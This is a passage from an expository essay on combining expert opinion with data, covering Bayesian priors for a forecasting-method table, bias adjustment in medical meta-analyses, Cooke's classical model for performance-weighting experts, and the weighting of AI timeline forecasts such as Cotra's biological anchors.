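and its standard deviation is 1/√(1/*s*² + 1/*e*²). Counting an advantage for A as positive, the estimate is (10/100 − 5/100) / (2/100), or 2.5 points in A's favour, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that A is better falls from 84% before the trial to 64% after it. The firm should still pick A, although the trial alone favoured B.

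A large enough trial with the same result would change the choice. The two methods would tie if the trial were twice as large, and B would lead by 2 points if it were four times as large.

The choice of *s* determines how much data it takes to correct the table. With both standard deviations at 10, the table counts as much as the trial, or 12 months of data if the trial covered 12 months. If the firm had set *s* to 3, the table would have counted as much as 11 years of data. The setting λ in Su and colleagues' regularised weights serves the same purpose.

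### How far to trust the table

The firm can estimate *s* from how earlier table entries performed. It first has to convert the table's points into expected differences in error, for example by regressing past differences in error on past differences in total score. Without this conversion, the 0.012 difference between Weber's top two methods can't be interpreted as a difference in accuracy.

The firm then compares each past prediction with its trial result. Suppose the results of five trials differed from the table's predictions by 4, −10, 18, −20 and 12 points. The average squared gap is 197. If each trial had a standard error of 10, noise in the trials accounts for 100 of this. The remaining 97 is the table's own error, so *s* is about 9.8. The gaps average close to zero, so the table did not consistently favor one side.

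With only five trials, the average squared gap could easily be off by 60%, so the true *s* could be anywhere from near 0 to about 15. A cautious firm would use a value towards the top of that range, because an *s* that is too large only makes the firm rely more on its trial.

### Adjusting clinical trials for bias

Medical statisticians have used expert opinion in this way on real decisions. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the evidence on anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Most of the studies were poor, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. The British agency NICE had therefore based its main conclusion on the two most relevant studies, which gave an odds ratio of 0.37 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.65).

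Turner and colleagues kept eight studies and adjusted each one for bias. They wrote down the question NICE wanted to answer, then described an ideal version of each study. Internal biases were differences between the real study and its ideal version, such as a lack of blinding. If the ideal version still differed from NICE's question, for example by using a different dose, they counted that as an external bias.

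Four assessors then judged how large an effect each bias could produce if the treatment did nothing. Each marked a range they thought twice as likely to contain the answer as not. If an assessor marked relative risks from 0.7 to 1.1, for example, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale would be 0.88. A study reporting 0.60 would become 0.60/0.88, or 0.68. The width of the range adds to the study's margin of error, so a standard error of 0.30 on the log scale would rise to 0.38.

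These judgements have a size, a direction and a stated uncertainty, all in the units of the result, unlike the points on a trial quality scale.

Adjusting one Swedish study for the biases that don't depend on how well the treatment works raised its odds ratio from 0.24 to 0.39 and the upper end of its interval from 1.10 to 3.04. After all adjustments, the combined result of all eight studies changed only from 0.28 to 0.25, but its variance almost tripled. Turner and colleagues calculate that the adjusted evidence was as informative as about 36 cases of women developing antibodies, compared with about 91 before. The injection still looked clearly effective. A later reanalysis, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, adjusted ten studies and got 0.31, close to NICE's figure from two studies.

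Nobody could check the adjusted answer against the true effect. The four assessors also wrote the paper and had read the original studies, so the results could have influenced their opinions. The adjustment removed all the unexplained disagreement between the studies, but this is weak evidence for the adjustment, because widening every study's margin of error makes disagreements look smaller anyway.

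### Opinion combined with measured bias

Researchers can also measure bias by comparing sound and flawed trials across many meta-analyses. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes meta-analyses that corrected the results of observational studies because separate evidence showed that the median study overstated the treatment effect by 30%. Such an average may not suit a particular trial, so an expert who has read about it could help.

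Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, tested ways to use both data from past trials and expert judgment. They estimated bias from 866 trials in 64 meta-analyses, then recruited 12 experienced reviewers and methodologists to judge the bias in trials from two other meta-analyses. One was on immunoglobulin for preventing sepsis in small or premature babies, and the other on antidepressants for people with physical illnesses.

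Their formal combination uses the same formula as the example of methods A and B. For the sepsis trials, the typical standard deviation was 0.16 for opinion and 0.09 for the data. These figures give the data 76% of the weight and opinion 24%, and the combined standard deviation is 0.08. The adjustments had these effects on the odds ratios:

| Adjustment | Sepsis (below 1 favours treatment) | Depression (above 1 favours treatment) |
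|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 2.56 |
| Measured bias only | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| Opinion only | 0.67 | 2.24 |
| Both, combined by formula | 0.67 | 2.29 |
| Opinion of assessors who had seen the data | 0.69 | 2.26 |

Every adjustment made the treatments look less effective. The evidence for antidepressants remained strong, while the already weak evidence for immunoglobulin became weaker. One sepsis result is puzzling because the combined estimate should have been closer to the estimate from the data, which were more precise, yet it matched the estimate from opinion alone. Rhodes and colleagues attribute this to the two sources giving similar estimates of bias, but that does not explain why the data alone gave 0.78.

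The assessors agreed far more after seeing the data. Without it, real differences between trials explained 16% of the variation in their sepsis estimates and 19% in their depression estimates. When they marked their opinions on a graph of the measured bias, these shares rose to 65% and 79%. Part of the increase was inevitable because everyone started from the same graph, and the increase does not show that their estimates became more accurate.

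Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, took the two flawed trials with the highest and lowest estimated bias from each meta-analysis and asked experts which was more biased. The experts called the two equally biased in 68% of their judgements. When they did choose one, they agreed with the estimates 79% of the time on blinding and on concealing the next patient's assignment, but only 59% of the time on the method of randomisation and 56% on missing data, which is little better than chance.

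The estimates for single trials are noisy, so noise rather than expert error may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, Turner and colleagues concluded that adding expert opinion to the measured bias may not reduce uncertainty much.

Their model also offers a better way to set a prior's spread. It separates the variation in bias among trials within a meta-analysis, κ, from the variation between meta-analyses, φ. A firm could do the same with its table's errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points within a product line, and the average error has a standard deviation of 8 points between lines, the standard deviation for a new line is √(6² + 8²), or 10. For a line with a long record it is about 6, because the firm knows that line's average error.

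### Testing the experts

A firm with no record of how its table performed can test the people who fill it in. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

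An expert whose ranges are right will find, on average, 5% of the true values below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula that compares these expected shares, *p*ᵢ, with the observed shares, *s*ᵢ, over *N* questions:

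2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would, by chance, get a value at least this large from the formula. Suppose one expert answers ten questions and has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals. The formula gives 0.89, which the usual chi-square approximation converts to a score of 0.83. A second expert has 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only about one should have. The formula gives 15.0, and the score is 0.002.

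The second score, information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. Calibration affects the product much more than information does. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would still have about 230 times the weight.

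The weights apply to the experts' whole distributions. Averaging only the ends of their ranges can produce false confidence. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example with two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. Their median estimates averaged over 500, according to Cooke's account in the magazine Resources. Combining their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a range from 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by performance gave a median of 230 and a range from 60 to 350.

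For a method table, a calibration question could ask how much lower one method's error was than another's on a series whose results the expert hasn't seen. The answers would also give the prior's spread. If an expert expects A to beat B by 10 points, with a 90% range from −6 to 26, that range implies a standard deviation of about 10 points.

The questions used to test experts should closely resemble the real task. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against assuming that skill at one type of question carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A quiz on how forecasting methods work would therefore be a poor test of whether someone can predict the methods' errors.

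### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts gave ranges so poor that a standard test would reject them. To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, the researchers shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled panels, which would almost never happen if all experts were equally good.

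Real differences help only if a handful of questions can reveal them. Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the questions that set them, so the argument has been about other questions. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions of real interest, which leaves them to hold back some of the calibration questions as a test:

| Test | Held back | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
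| Clemen (2008) | One question at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke (2017) | 20% of questions | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% of questions | 42 of 49 studies |

The last set of studies includes the 33 from the row above it, so the two results are not independent. Clemen's result could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng also held back one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

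Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that holding back one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted all ten tosses, they get equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 0.5. If one tail is held back, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of that tail drops to 0.32. The same drop occurs whichever toss is held back.

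The bias is real, but the example also shows that such weights can be unstable. Larger panels have the same problem. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of holding back three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

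The advantage of performance weights depends on the measure. Out of sample, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower. A firm that mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights. In *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization project on food poisoning, performance weights had the higher combined score in 62% of cases, and equal weights were again slightly better calibrated.

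*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) tests five measures of calibration on the 49 studies, and four favour performance weights. Cooke also co-authored that paper, so most of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators.

For single-number predictions, asking experts for ranges matters more than how their answers are weighted. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave 46% more error than combining their distributions with equal weights, and 65% more than combining them with performance weights. Equal weights therefore had only about 13% more error than performance weights. The same questions appear to have been used both to set the performance weights and to measure the error, which favours performance weights.

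Performance weights help most when at least one expert on the panel is very well calibrated. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the out-of-sample combined score of performance weights was 2.1 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern with language models instead of human experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights did better when the pool included unreliable ones.

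Other ways of pooling experts may work as well as the classical model. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian method on 45 earlier studies. The method had a 0.999 probability of beating equal weights, but only a 0.66 probability of beating the classical model. The classical model's calibration score may also need correcting, because it treats the questions as independent. If one unexpected event affects five answers, they provide less evidence than five unrelated answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes an adjustment for this.

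### Weights on AI timeline forecasts

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and some forecasts have almost none that resemble the real one. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable to train. She used six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the computation required, and weighted them by judgement:

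| Anchor | What it assumes | Cotra's weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% | 15% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from brief tasks | 20% | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with longer tasks | 30% | 15% |
| Long horizon | The same, with very long tasks | 15% | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 15% |
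| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution | 10% | 15% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

Equal weighting would move 20 points of weight, 15 from the medium-horizon anchor and 5 from the short-horizon one. The probability for any year is a weighted average of the anchors' probabilities, so it could change by at most 20 points. The chance by 2052 would therefore lie between 30% and 70%, and probably much closer to 50%, because weight would move to both the anchor that requires the least compute and the one that requires the most.

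In 2023 the research group Epoch reviewed forecasts of transformative AI, including Cotra's, and combined them using weights that its staff assigned by judgement. Cotra's forecast already contained hand-assigned weights, so this added a second layer. Averaging several people's weights reduces the influence of any one person, but the staff had no record of past successes on such questions to guide them.

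As of December 2026, the median date is still more than 25 years away, so nobody can score the forecast directly. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she came to think short training tasks were more likely to be enough. This suggests her original weights favoured late dates too much, though the evidence is her revised opinion, not an outcome.

The passage of time corrects such weights very slowly. Suppose the lifetime anchor had implied a 30% chance of transformative AI by now and the other anchors none. If transformative AI has not arrived, the lifetime anchor's weight should fall only from 5% to 3.6%. Questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how much computation the largest training run used, would test forecasters sooner. But they would address the question of interest only indirectly, and skill at answering them might not carry over to it.
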